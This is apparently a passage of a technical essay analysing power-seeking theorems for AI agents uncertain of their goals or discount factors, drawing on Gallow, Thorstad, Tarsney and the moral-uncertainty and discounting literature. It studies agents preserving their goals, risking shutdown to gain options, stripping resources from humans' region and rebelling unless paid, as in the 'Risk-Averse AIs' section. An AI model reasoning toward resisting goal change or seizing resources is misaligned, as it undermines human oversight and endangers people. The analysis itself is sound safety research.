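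The learner can take this risk even if death has a utility of 0 under every goal. Suppose the safe option leads to one ending, while surviving one round gives the learner a choice of two, and the utilities of all three endings are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Playing has an expected utility of 5/6 × 2/3, or about 0.56, compared with 0.5 for the safe option, so a learner that seeks options may risk death to get them.

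The remaining bias in Gallow's analysis is toward keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or change them and certainly choose a. If it cares about both the prize and whether its desires change, it keeps its desires in two of the three relevant worlds. With identically distributed values, it therefore keeps them two-thirds of the time. The learner always keeps its unknown goal because, for uniform utilities, a later choice guided by that goal is worth 2/3 on average, while a fixed result is worth 1/2. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require goal preservation at all.

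Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support predictions of catastrophe. An outcome can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. Also, an agent may have no reason to pursue something that would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with his aims, but he doesn't think becoming one is worth the time and risk. He adds that proving that power is useful is uninteresting if "power" just means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up.

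Tarsney replies that his results also show when agents will make sacrifices and take risks to gain power, and that they cover more specific goals such as survival. Staying alive offers an agent at least as much power as dying if, by staying alive and doing nothing, it could obtain roughly the same lottery as the only one it would have left if it died. He also thinks a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry.

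Tarsney accepts that an agent might dislike the act of seeking power, in which case no goal would be absolutely convergent. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction. If a learner gives equal credence to an aversion and an equally strong attraction, the two cancel out in its decision, leaving only the value of the extra options. An agent whose randomly drawn goal includes a strong aversion would refuse to seek power, whereas the learner would seek it and might regret it afterwards.

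### Thorstad on permuted goals

Power-seeking theorems often count the ways of reassigning rewards to states. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) considers two ways such a count might bear on behaviour. The first is that designers and environments could perhaps have given the agent one of the permuted goals instead. Thorstad thinks this underestimates their ability to steer an agent away from catastrophic goals. The second is that the count might help predict how an agent with given credences behaves. But the count is irrelevant to that, because the agent acts on its credences, which already include any uncertainty about its reward.

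Turner and Tadepalli partly defend the claim about training. They conjecture that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an advanced agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. Thorstad answers that the conjecture goes well beyond what they prove and needs a separate argument.

A permuted goal, which swaps the values of different outcomes, can matter to an agent that is unsure of its goal as long as the agent gives it some credence, regardless of how easily training could have produced it. Thorstad gives the example of a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He argues that the person could not easily have had these values the other way round, and that a longer list of possible crimes would not make the person much more likely to commit one.

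Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.999 in these values and 0.001 in the reverse. If it must act now, helping is worth 0.999 − 0.1 = 0.899 and robbing is worth about −99.9, so it helps. If it will learn its goal before acting, having both options is worth 1. The option to rob is therefore worth 0.101, about a tenth of what the agent expects from helping. Thorstad's objection is weaker here because the agent gives the reversed goal some credence and the stakes under that goal are high. Adding blackmail to the list would make no difference unless the agent gave some credence to a goal under which blackmail was best.

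### Dreamland

Thorstad also uses a thought experiment called Dreamland to test arguments based on counting states. Dreamland replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which an agent might do nothing but count sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem of Turner and colleagues implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

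Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem have two possible replies. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could avert the danger by teaching agents about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly. But then the fact that shutdown is only one state is weak evidence about whether agents will avoid it.

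The learner's credence determines how much the number of states matters. Suppose a very patient learner can either enter a Dreamland with nine states or stay outside and later pick one of three end states with independent uniform rewards. Staying outside is worth 0.75. If the nine Dreamland rewards are also independent and uniform, entering is worth 0.9. If the learner is certain that all nine rewards are equal, entering is worth only 0.5, because learning which goal is right gives it no reason to prefer one Dreamland state over another.

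If the learner has credence r that the rewards are equal and 1 − r that they are independent, Dreamland is worth 0.9 − 0.4r, so the learner enters only if r is below 0.375. Thorstad's dilemma is therefore a serious objection to predicting the learner's choice by counting states without considering how differently the candidate goals value them, but it is not an objection to the learner's own reasoning.

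### From some power to catastrophic power

Thorstad objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about an agent's designers, and this objection becomes stronger when the distribution of goals is the agent's own credence. An observer might adopt a symmetric distribution because she knows nothing about the agent, but an agent that adopts one about itself must have no evidence that its goal favours any outcome over another. Thorstad thinks an agent clever enough to disempower humanity would also be able to understand moral reasons, and such an agent would probably know something about what its designers wanted.

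The learner needs a symmetric credence only when A and B must be relabelled to be compared. When one set simply contains the other, it needs only some credence in a goal that favours one of the extra lotteries. If it could get the result of shutdown by staying alive and doing nothing, staying alive would never be worse than shutting down, however good its evidence about its designers. The objection does not undermine this part of the case for power-seeking, provided that staying alive has no disadvantages of its own.

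Thorstad's main complaint is that the argument for catastrophe needs agents that would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, which is much more than a preference for some additional power. Thorstad himself expects to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

This gap remains wide for the learner. Its preference for more options is certain but can be tiny, as in the choice worth 1/36. Tarsney's reply about nearly absolute power covers cases where the gain is large, but it also depends on the costs being moderate under the agent's goal. An agent that is unsure of its goal has to consider the costs under all its candidate goals.

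Thorstad discusses a model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2015) in which an agent moves resources between regions of the universe. The agent will strip a region it cares about of resources if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. Suppose stripping the region where humans live gains 0.05 units of utility elsewhere under every goal. If 90% of agents with randomly drawn goals don't care about that region, and the other 10% would lose 1 unit by stripping it, then 90% of the agents will strip it.

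An agent that assigns the same probabilities to its possible goals, and has no prospect of learning which one it has, leaves the region alone because it expects stripping it to gain 0.05 and lose 0.1. If the agent will learn its goal and can wait without losing anything, it also leaves the region alone for now, but it keeps the means to strip it and is 90% confident that it eventually will.

The result depends on how the learner compares a loss of 1 under one goal with a gain of 0.05 under another. Tarsney can put every random agent's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 without affecting its choices, because each agent consults only its own goal. The learner averages across goals, so the scale of each goal's utilities affects its choices. In the choice between up and down, the learner would go up if it multiplied the utilities of every goal that favors outcome 1 by more than two.

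## Candidate goals measured on different scales

An agent that is certain of its goal can multiply all its rewards by the same positive number without changing its choices. If the robot at the Dock assigned rewards of 10 to the Workshop, 6 to Off and 3 to the Hall, instead of 1, 0.6 and 0.3, going to the Workshop would be worth 83.7 and shutting down would be worth 54. The robot would still go to the Workshop.

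This is no longer true once the robot has several candidate goals. With equal credence in this goal and in one that swaps the Workshop and the Garden, the robot shut down, because shutting down was worth 5.4 on average and carrying on 4.32. Doubling every number in the second goal would not change the behaviour of a robot certain of that goal. But for the uncertain robot, shutting down is now worth 8.1 on average and going to the Garden 8.505, so it carries on.

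Doubling one candidate goal's rewards has the same effect as doubling the odds the robot gives that goal. The robot can't find the right scale by studying its past behaviour, because if it was pursuing a single goal, every positive multiple of that goal would have led to the same behaviour. It therefore needs a common scale from some other source before it can average the goals. The argument that averaging dilutes power-seeking also assumes that all the candidate goals use the same scale.

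### A sure unit or a chance of 1,000

Suppose an agent has credence q in goal B and 1 − q in goal A. Goal A requires 1 unit of resources, and further units add nothing. Under goal B, every unit is worth the same. The agent can take 1 unit for sure or a gamble with a 20% chance of 1,000 units and an 80% chance of nothing. It would take the sure unit if it were certain of A and the gamble if it were certain of B.

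Let fulfilling A be worth 1 and let each unit be worth k under B. The expected utilities are

$$\text{sure unit: }(1-q)+kq\qquad\qquad\text{gamble: }0.2(1-q)+200kq$$

so the agent gambles if

$$\frac{q}{1-q}>\frac{0.8}{199k}$$

If both goals run from 0 to 1, then 1,000 units are worth 1 under B and k is 0.001. The agent then gambles only if its credence in B is above about 80%. If each unit is instead worth 1 under B, a credence of about 0.4% is enough. Other values of k can put the threshold anywhere between 0% and 100%.

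If 10% of agents had goal B and each agent was certain of its goal, 10% of them would gamble. A single agent with a credence of 10% in B always gambles on one of these scales and never gambles on the other. Uncertainty can therefore make an agent much bolder or much more cautious than most agents with randomly drawn goals.

The scale matters even if the agent can learn its goal before choosing. Suppose waiting to learn carries a 10% chance of losing both options. If each unit is worth 1 under B, the agent waits only if its credence in B is between about 0.06% and 3.4%. If both goals are scaled from 0 to 1, it waits only if that credence is between about 36% and 97%. An agent with a credence of 20% would therefore choose without waiting in both cases, but it would gamble under the first scale and take the sure unit under the second.

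### Looking for a shared unit

One way to set the scale is to choose two outcomes that both goals rank in the same order, and treat the difference between them as equally important under both goals. Both goals rank 1 unit above none, and using that comparison gives k = 1. Both also rank 1,000 units above none, and using that comparison gives k = 0.001. Each comparison looks neutral, but one leads to a threshold of 0.4% and the other to 80%.

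Philosophers face the same difficulty when they ask how people should act if they are unsure which moral theory is true. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) compare utilitarianism, which counts all gains in wellbeing equally, with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. In their example, utilitarian value is the number of years lived, prioritarian value is the square root of that number, and a drug gives somebody nine more years of life. For a person who has lived 16 years, the drug adds 9 units of utilitarian value and 1 unit of prioritarian value. For a person who has lived 64 years, it adds 9 utilitarian units and about 0.54 prioritarian units. One prioritarian unit therefore equals 9 utilitarian units if the theories are assumed to value the drug equally for the younger person, but about 16.5 if they are assumed to value it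 equally for the older person.

MacAskill and colleagues nevertheless think that many such comparisons are meaningful. On their view, value has an absolute scale, and multiplying all the values in a moral theory by a constant produces a different theory, in which one can also have some credence. An agent could likewise be uncertain about the scale of each candidate goal.

If the agent averages over its uncertainty about k, the result depends on which goal's value it holds fixed. Suppose it thinks that k is equally likely to be 0.001 or 1. If it fixes the value of fulfilling A at 1, the average k is about 0.5, and it gambles when its credence in B is above 0.8%. If it instead fixes the value of a unit under B at 1, fulfilling A is worth either 1,000 or 1, or about 500 on average, and it gambles only when its credence in B is above 67%. The two methods therefore lead to opposite choices when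 its credence in B is between 0.8% and 67%. An absolute scale would remove this ambiguity, but only if the agent had credences about where each goal lies on it.

### Averaging or following one goal

MacAskill and colleagues defend maximizing expected choiceworthiness as the default rule. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a theory. With candidate goals in place of theories, this is the averaging rule the agent has used so far. Their main argument is that we should treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. They imagine Sophie, who is sure she shouldn't eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person, and it would be strange if she had to find out before deciding how to weigh the risk.

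The same seems true of an agent that cannot tell whether it is unsure of its goal or of what would fulfil it. But the rule cannot be used to evaluate the gamble until somebody supplies k.

An agent that follows its most probable theory, an approach known as "my favourite theory", does not need k. It gambles if its credence in B is above 50%. But the result depends on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe somebody with a credence of 90% in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions of it, and 10% in egoism. Egoism is then the favourite, although the person is 90% sure that it is false. If B were split into ten equally likely versions that differed only in rare cases, our agent would not gamble until its total credence in them passed about 91%.

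The agent could instead choose the option that is most likely to be best. This rule restores the 50% threshold however finely the agent divides B, but it still ignores the stakes. With 49% credence in B, the agent would refuse the gamble even for a prize of a billion units. With 51% credence, it would gamble even for a prize of 6 units, although the gamble would then gain only 0.2 units on average under B and have an 80% chance of failure under A.

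### Giving each goal an equal say

Normalization rules keep the averaging but are meant to set the scale without favouring any theory. Range normalization, which the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed, treats the best options under every theory as equally good and the worst as equally bad. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, object that it gives too much weight to theories that sort all options into two groups. Suppose Sophie has a credence of 1% in a theory that forbids all lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. Under range normalization, a lie is as bad on the first theory as those ten billion lives are on the second, so she shouldn't lie to a murderer even to save her family.

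Goal A also sorts outcomes into two groups, since the agent either has its 1 unit or doesn't. If the range includes every amount of resources the agent could conceivably get, the difference between 0 and 1 unit under A counts as much as the difference between 0 and the largest of those amounts under B. If there is no largest amount, B has no finite range and the rule can't be applied.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance normalization. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it depends on the values a theory assigns to all the options, not only the best and worst. They argue that a theory's influence is its distance from indifference between all options. For a finite set of equally weighted options, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) measures this distance, so theories with equal variance have equal influence. Variance is also defined for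 many goals that have no best or worst outcome.

A variance depends on how much weight each possibility gets, and in the gamble the choice of weights can matter as much as the choice of rule.

| How the agent scales the two goals | Credence in B above which it gambles |
|---|---|
| Equal value for the first unit | 0.4% |
| Equal variance: weight of 1% on 1,000 units, the rest split between 0 and 1 unit | 44% |
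| Equal variance: equal weights on 0, 1 and 1,000 units | 80% |
| Equal range: from 0 to 1,000 units | 80% |
| Equal range: from 0 to 1 million units | 99.98% |

These scales apply to outcomes. One could also normalize over only the agent's current options, which MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer because people can roughly survey those options. With only two options, range and variance normalization both put the threshold at 50%, because each goal has one better and one worse option and both methods make the difference between them the same size for every goal.

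Adding a third option that is useless under both goals can change this. If the agent can also throw its unit away and get nothing, the threshold falls to about 45% under range normalization and 47% under variance normalization. An agent with 48% credence in B would therefore take the sure unit when it had two options, but gamble when it could also throw the unit away. *Statistical normalization methods*, which shares two authors with *Moral Uncertainty*, rejects this narrow version, partly because it can recommend a over b, b over c, and c over a. Normalizing over all the choices an agent might face avoids this cycle, but few agents could work out what those choices are. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on related work, no normalization can respect unanimous preferences, keep any one utility function from dictating the result, and be independent of irrelevant alternatives.

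Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* raises a problem for rules that avoid comparing values across theories, including my favourite theory and variance normalization. These rules can recommend a series of choices that is worse under every theory than the opposite series. Suppose an agent has 60% credence in goal A and 40% in goal B on Monday, and new evidence reverses these credences by Tuesday. On Monday it is offered a choice that gains 1 under A and loses 10 under B. On Tuesday it is offered one that gains 1 under B and loses 10 under A. If it follows the more probable goal each day, it accepts both offers and ends up 9 worse off under each goal than if it had refused both.

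### Bargaining between goals

An agent that treated its candidate goals as parties to a negotiation could agree on Monday to refuse both offers. Newberry and Ord develop this idea as the Moral Parliament, in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate before they vote. Newberry and Ord tentatively suggest that each option should win with a probability equal to its share of the votes, so that a majority can't ignore everyone else.

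Without negotiation, the agent in our example would gamble with probability q, but negotiation may lead to a better result. Suppose an insurer offers to replace the lost unit if the gamble fails, in return for 500 of the 1,000 units if it succeeds. Gambling with this insurance is certain to fulfil A and yields 100.8 units on average under B. If q is below about 50%, this is better than the vote under both goals.

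*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) describes a related approach in which a representative of each theory gets a share of the agent's resources in proportion to the agent's credence in that theory. If the agent had ten units, could gamble with each separately, and had a credence of 30% in B, B's representative would start with three units to gamble and A's with seven to keep. But A requires only one of those seven, so B's representative could bargain for the other six by offering little in return.

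The weakness of the parliamentary approach is that it leaves a lot unspecified. Bostrom (2009), who was working on it with Ord, called an early version a metaphor that was probably not literally correct. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Cotton-Barratt and Greaves, 2023) makes it more precise with a version of the Nash solution, a standard rule from bargaining theory. In its usual weighted form, the rule takes each party's gain compared with no agreement, raises it to the power of that party's weight, multiplies the results together, and picks the option with the highest product.

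If failure to agree leaves the agent with nothing, and the agent can gamble with any probability r, it should maximize

$$(1-0.8r)^{1-q}\,(1+199r)^{q}$$

Multiplying B's utilities by k multiplies this expression by k^q, which doesn't change the best r, so the goals don't need a common scale. The agent never gambles if q is below 0.4% and always gambles if q is above 80%. In between, r rises steadily with q, reaching about 62% when q is 50%. The two thresholds are the same as those from the two scales in the original example.

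However, the answer depends on what would happen without an agreement. If each goal would then determine the choice with a probability equal to the agent's credence in it, no bargain over these two options could improve on that for both goals, and r would equal q. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves find that their bargaining model behaves in many of the ways people had hoped, but that maximizing expected choiceworthiness with a suitable normalization does too. They leave open which is better.

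### Improbable goals with enormous stakes

Averaging has another difficulty if each unit is worth 1 under B. With a prize of N units, the agent gambles when its credence in B is above 4/(N − 1). For a prize of a billion units, a credence of about four in a billion is enough. An agent almost certain of A would then act almost exactly as if it were certain of B.

MacAskill and colleagues call this the problem of fanaticism. In their example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is nearly sure that utilitarianism is correct, but has a small credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. If he averages over the theories, he should not lie, however small that credence is. But he should also have some credence in a theory on which it is infinitely wrong to let the ten people die, which makes the expected value of not lying infinitely negative too. He also cannot rule out theories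 on which lying, or not lying, is infinitely right. Once he includes those, neither option has a well-defined expected value.

They reply that the same problem arises for improbable outcomes under a single theory, such as a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven, so the objection isn't specific to averaging over theories. They also suggest that absolute prohibitions may only rank options, without implying how much worse one is than another. These replies help little with goal B, which involves no infinities and implies how much better one outcome is than another.

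High stakes can also prevent an agent from seeking power. Suppose the agent has a credence of 10% in B, under which each unit is worth 1, and 1% in a goal under which taking the gamble is a wrong worth −10,000. Gambling for 1,000 units has an expected gain of about 20 from B and an expected loss of 100 from the prohibition, so the agent takes the sure unit. But if the penalty stays fixed as the prize grows, the expected gain from B exceeds the expected loss once the prize is above roughly 5,000 units, and the agent gambles.

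### Bounds and the diminishing value of resources

If every candidate goal's utilities lie between 0 and 1 on the common scale, a goal with a credence of 1% can change the difference in expected utility between two options by at most 0.01. This is a strong argument for bounded utilities, because it means that no prize, however large, can make an improbable goal outweigh a clear preference under the others.

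Bounded utilities also limit how much an agent will risk for resources. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value wealth w roughly according to

$$u(w)=1-e^{-\alpha w}$$

which rises toward 1 but never reaches it. A larger α makes additional wealth lose its value faster. With w in dollars and α = 0.01, suppose an AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of gaining it almost unlimited wealth and would otherwise leave it with nothing. If it also thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it for cooperating, an offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. An AI that valued every dollar equally would hold out for roughly half the universe or more.

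An AI's doubt about its goal could undo this. Suppose an AI has 99% credence in this utility function and 1% in a goal that values every dollar at 0.01, which is about what the first dollar is worth under the utility function. Even if people offered it $1,000, it would rebel whenever success would bring more than about $1,200. The average of a bounded goal and an unbounded one is unbounded, so training an AI to be fairly confident in a risk-averse goal would not be enough by itself.

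If additional resources quickly lose value under every candidate goal, the agent can sometimes choose without a common scale. If B in the original gamble is replaced by a goal that values x units at 1 − e^(−αx), with α above about 0.22, the sure unit is better than the gamble under this goal too, so the agent takes it regardless of its credences and k. But raising α helps only up to a point. *Risk-Averse AIs* warns that an AI with too high an α would rather steal $10 with near certainty than wait for a larger but less certain payment.

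MacAskill and colleagues think that bounds have severe problems of their own, because they can make choices depend on the past in odd ways and lead to bizarre recommendations near the bound. The formula for u(w) avoids part of this for an agent certain of that goal, which takes the same monetary risks however rich it already is. But the risks that an agent with several candidate goals takes do depend on its wealth. Once it has $1,000, another dollar is worth only about 1/22,000 as much as the first under that goal, while the stakes under its other goals may be unchanged. Money it received long ago could therefore determine which goal it acts on today.

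## An agent unsure how much to discount the future

The candidate goals so far reward different states but share one discount factor. An agent can also be unsure how patient it is. For example, if its training included only choices with immediate results, its past behaviour would fit a patient goal and an impatient one equally well. Each candidate goal then consists of a reward function and a discount factor.

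Suppose the agent knows its reward function and assigns equal probability to discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99. No single discount factor weights rewards as this mixture does. The average factor, 0.945, gives the right weight to a reward one step away but far too little to a reward a hundred steps away. This differs from the case where only the reward function was in doubt, in which an agent that would never learn its goal behaved like one certain of the mean reward function.

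### Why the lowest rate wins in the long run

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, asked how economists should value the distant effects of projects such as limiting climate change when nobody knows the future return on capital. A discount rate r corresponds to a discount factor of e<sup>−r</sup> per step, so a lower rate means a higher factor. Weitzman mainly argued for averaging the possible discount factors for each date, rather than the rates.

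Let p<sub>j</sub> be the credence in discount factor γ<sub>j</sub>. A reward of 1 after t steps is then worth

$$A(t)=\sum_j p_j\gamma_j^{\,t}$$

now. Waiting one more step multiplies this by

$$\frac{A(t+1)}{A(t)}=\sum_j w_j(t)\,\gamma_j,\qquad w_j(t)=\frac{p_j\gamma_j^{\,t}}{\sum_i p_i\gamma_i^{\,t}}$$

This is again an average of the candidate factors, but the weights change with t. If γ<sub>1</sub> is the highest factor, the weight on any other factor, divided by the weight on γ<sub>1</sub>, is

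$$\frac{w_j(t)}{w_1(t)}=\frac{p_j}{p_1}\left(\frac{\gamma_j}{\gamma_1}\right)^{t}$$

which shrinks to zero as t grows. In the end, only the highest factor matters. Weitzman proves this in continuous time, and his proof also covers rates that vary at first, as long as each settles down in the long run.

| Steps ahead | Value now of a reward of 1 | Effective factor per step | Weight on the factor 0.99 |
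|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.945 | 0.945 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.627 | 0.954 | 72% |
| 30 | 0.391 | 0.969 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.183 | 0.983 | 99.99% |

The effective factor is the constant discount factor that would give the same value at that distance. At 100 steps, almost all the value comes from the possibility that the agent is patient. An agent that averaged the two rates instead would value a reward 100 steps away at 0.003, nearly 60 times less.

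The result depends on the unknown discount factor persisting from one step to the next. If it were redrawn at every step, with 0.9 and 0.99 equally likely, the average value of a reward after t steps would be 0.945<sup>t</sup>, and the effective factor would never rise. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000), which estimates the size of the effect from two centuries of US interest rates, likewise finds that distant effects should be discounted at lower rates when the future rate is uncertain and persistent. Interest rates may not be persistent enough, but an agent with one fixed goal that it doesn't know meets the condition.

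### Giving up 1 now

Acquiring resources usually lowers an agent's reward at first and raises it later. Suppose the agent can give up a reward of 1 now for a larger reward after some number of steps. The table shows how large the later reward has to be to make the trade worthwhile.

| Steps until the payoff | Certain of 0.9 | Certain of 0.99 | Equal credence in both | Certain of 0.945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
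| 1 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 2.87 | 1.11 | 1.60 | 1.76 |
| 30 | 23.6 | 1.35 | 2.56 | 5.5 |
| 100 | about 37,600 | 2.73 | 5.46 | 286 |

The uncertain agent will give up 1 now to receive 4 after 30 steps, but an agent certain that its discount factor is 0.945 will not. The uncertain agent never requires more than twice the smallest payoff the patient agent would accept, because it gives a probability of one half to being patient. Uncertainty about the reward function reduced the average gain from staying on, but uncertainty about the discount factor makes slow accumulation more attractive than it would be at the average factor.

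If the two candidate goals also reward different things, the agent may pursue them in turn. Suppose the agent can move freely between the Workshop and the Garden. It has a credence of 0.7 in an impatient goal, which rewards only the Garden and has a discount factor of 0.9. It has a credence of 0.3 in a patient goal, which rewards only the Workshop and has a discount factor of 0.99. At step t, being in the Garden is worth 0.7 × 0.9<sup>t</sup> and being in the Workshop is worth 0.3 × 0.99<sup>t</sup>. The agent therefore spends the first nine steps in the Garden and all later steps in the Workshop.

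If the doors lock behind the agent, its first move determines its whole future. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10 at a discount factor of 0.9 and to 100 at 0.99. The Garden's expected value is therefore 7 (70% of 10) and the Workshop's is 30 (30% of 100), so the agent goes to the Workshop, although it is 70% sure that its goal doesn't reward being there.

### Larger sets of end states

Discount factors near 1 matter because power-seeking theorems are easiest to apply at the limit, where agents maximize their long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues showed that most reward functions then favour larger sets of end states.

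The result applies only partly to agents that still discount the future slightly. POWER changes continuously as the discount factor approaches 1, so an action that strictly increases POWER at the limit also does so at factors close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave to later work whether the same holds for optimal actions. They conjecture that at factors near 1, optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents.

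Under Weitzman's result, the agent's effective discount factor rises only toward the highest factor in which it has any credence, and only for distant rewards. But that can be enough to make the agent carry on as often as it would at the limit. In the earlier count of 24 reward assignments, the robot carried on under 12 at a discount factor of 0.1, and under 18 both at 0.9 and at the limit. A robot that divides its credence between 0.1 and 0.9 carries on under 18 whenever its credence in 0.9 is above about 2%.

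The case least favourable to carrying on shows why. In it, Off has a reward of 0.6, the Hall 0, and one of the rooms 1. Carrying on loses about 0.056 in total if the discount factor is 0.1 and gains 2.7 if it is 0.9, so odds of about 1 to 49 in favour of 0.9 are enough to justify carrying on.

### Totals that grow with patience

The threshold of 2% is so low partly because a patient goal produces larger totals, a problem of scale like those that normalization rules address. One remedy is to multiply each candidate's total by (1 − γ), as the definition of POWER does in a slightly different form. A constant reward of 1 then has the same total under every discount factor. With this change, the robot needs a credence of almost 16% in the discount factor 0.9 before it carries on under all 18 assignments.

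The same rescaling changes the investment decision. With equal credence in discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, a reward now counts ten times as much under the impatient candidate as under the patient one. The agent then gives up 1 now only for a payoff of at least 9.5 after 30 steps, compared with 2.56 without the rescaling. Weitzman's limit still holds, because any fixed weights on the candidates act like the credences p<sub>j</sub> in his proof. The weights affect how soon the patient candidate dominates, and here the rescaling delays this by about 24 steps.

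Without rescaling, an agent that allows for discount factors up to 1 may have no finite expected total of discounted reward. If its credence over the discount factor is uniform between 0 and 1, a reward of 1 after t steps is worth 1/(1 + t) on average. A reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows without limit. Such an agent would accept any finite loss of reward now for a permanent increase in its reward, however small. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* finds a similar problem in climate economics, where even a minute probability of a discount rate close to zero can make the expected total of future damage grow without limit.

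Multiplying by (1 − γ) makes the total weight finite. With the same uniform credence, a reward after t steps then has a weight of 1/((t + 1)(t + 2)), and these weights add up to 1, with half on the present step. Depending on the scale, the same credence can therefore produce an agent that sacrifices anything for permanent gains or one that cares as much about the present step as about all later steps combined.

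### Gollier's opposite answer

The economist Christian Gollier reached the opposite conclusion from Weitzman by an argument that looks just as natural. Suppose capital will grow by a factor of either 1/0.9 or 1/0.99 per step, with equal probability. Weitzman converts a project's payoff into present units. One unit after 30 steps is worth either 0.042 or 0.74 now, which averages 0.39, so a project that costs 1 now has to pay 2.56 after 30 steps to break even.

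Gollier instead calculated what the project's cost would be worth at the time of the payoff. One unit invested elsewhere would grow to either 23.6 or 1.35 after 30 steps, depending on the rate. The average is about 12.5, so the project has to return at least that much. Under this method, the effective rate rises toward the highest candidate rate as the payoff moves further away. At 100 steps, the effective discount factor per step is 0.906, compared with 0.983 under Weitzman's method.

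Gollier and Weitzman settled the dispute for a simple economy in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009 working paper; *Economics Letters*, 2010). They point out that an extra unit of consumption is worth less to richer people, and that people will be much richer after 30 steps if returns are high. In their model, people choose their saving optimally once they learn the return, and both methods weight each scenario by the value of an extra unit of consumption in that scenario. The two methods then give the same discount rate, which falls over time toward the lowest candidate.

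Suppose the value of consumption in the example above is its logarithm. In this special case people consume the same amount today whatever the return, so Weitzman's original calculation needs no correction. But the value of an extra unit after 30 steps is proportional to 0.9<sup>30</sup> in the high-return scenario and to 0.99<sup>30</sup> in the other, so Gollier's average should give the high-return scenario a weight of only 5.4%. The average is then 0.054 × 23.6 + 0.946 × 1.35, which is again 2.56.

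This reconciliation does not directly apply to an agent unsure of its own discount factor. Gollier and Weitzman use the same utility function in every scenario, so the value of an extra unit can be compared between scenarios. An agent with two candidate discount factors has two utility functions, and their model does not determine whether a unit now or a unit after 30 steps should count equally under both. The agent gets Weitzman's 2.56 if it counts a unit now equally under both functions, and Gollier's 12.5 if it counts a unit after 30 steps equally.

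One reason to still prefer Weitzman's limit is that Gollier's effective rate keeps rising only because his calculation moves the date of equal value along with the payoff. The later the payoff, the more weight this gives the impatient candidate. If an agent fixed any single date, even step 30, the weights on its candidates would also be fixed, and its effective factor would approach 0.99 for payoffs far beyond that date.

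### When the agent starts again with equal weights

Suppose the agent expects a choice at step 30 between an immediate reward of 1 and a reward of 1.3 ten steps later. At step 0, it gives equal credence to discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99. The earlier reward is then worth 0.391 and the later one 0.444, so the agent plans to wait. If it again gives the two discount factors equal weight at step 30, the earlier reward is worth 1 and the later one 0.81, so it abandons its plan and takes the earlier reward.

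An agent certain of either discount factor would never change its mind like this. The economist R. H. Strotz proved in 1955 that, when there is no uncertainty and discounting depends on the time between the choice and the reward, only a constant discount factor avoids such reversals. Following Omar Azfar, Halevy (2005) notes in *Diminishing Impatience* that a constant but unknown discount rate leads to inconsistent choices.

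The agent could avoid this by keeping its original weights and discounting everything from step 0. At step 30 it would then put a weight of 95% on the factor 0.99 and wait for the 1.3. But it would act more and more patiently over time even though its credence in that factor stayed at one half, since the passage of time is not evidence about its goal's discount factor.

An agent that starts again at every step may keep planning to accumulate resources later and never do it. If it foresees this, it has a reason to remove some of its own options. In the example, it would give up as much as 0.053 at step 0 to ensure that it waits at step 30. This is another preference for commitment, which Kreps's theorem rules out.

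### Survival as evidence

The same numbers describe an agent that values later rewards as much as earlier ones but may not survive to collect them. If it faces a constant 10% risk of destruction at each step, a reward after t steps is worth 0.9<sup>t</sup> times as much as the same reward now. This risk is called the hazard rate. In *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, Sozou (1998) used uncertainty about it to explain why people and animals seem more impatient about the near future than about the distant future.

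If the agent has equal credence in a 10% and a 1% risk of not surviving each step, its choices at step 0 match those of an agent unsure of its patience. Their later choices differ because surviving gives the first agent evidence that the risk is low. It had a 4% chance of surviving 30 steps under the higher risk and a 74% chance under the lower one, so if it survives them, its credence in the lower risk rises to 95%. Its updated credences are exactly the weights it needs to carry out its original plan, so it waits for the 1.3.

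Halevy proves this more generally. An agent that updates its credences on survival keeps to its plans if and only if its discounting for time alone is exponential, whatever the pattern of risk. He also allows for ageing, with a risk that grows exponentially with age and is proportional to the agent's unknown frailty. If the agent's credences over its frailty are exponentially distributed, its expected risk still falls with age when the risk's growth rate is below the average frailty it initially assumed, because the evidence of low frailty from having survived outweighs the effect of ageing.

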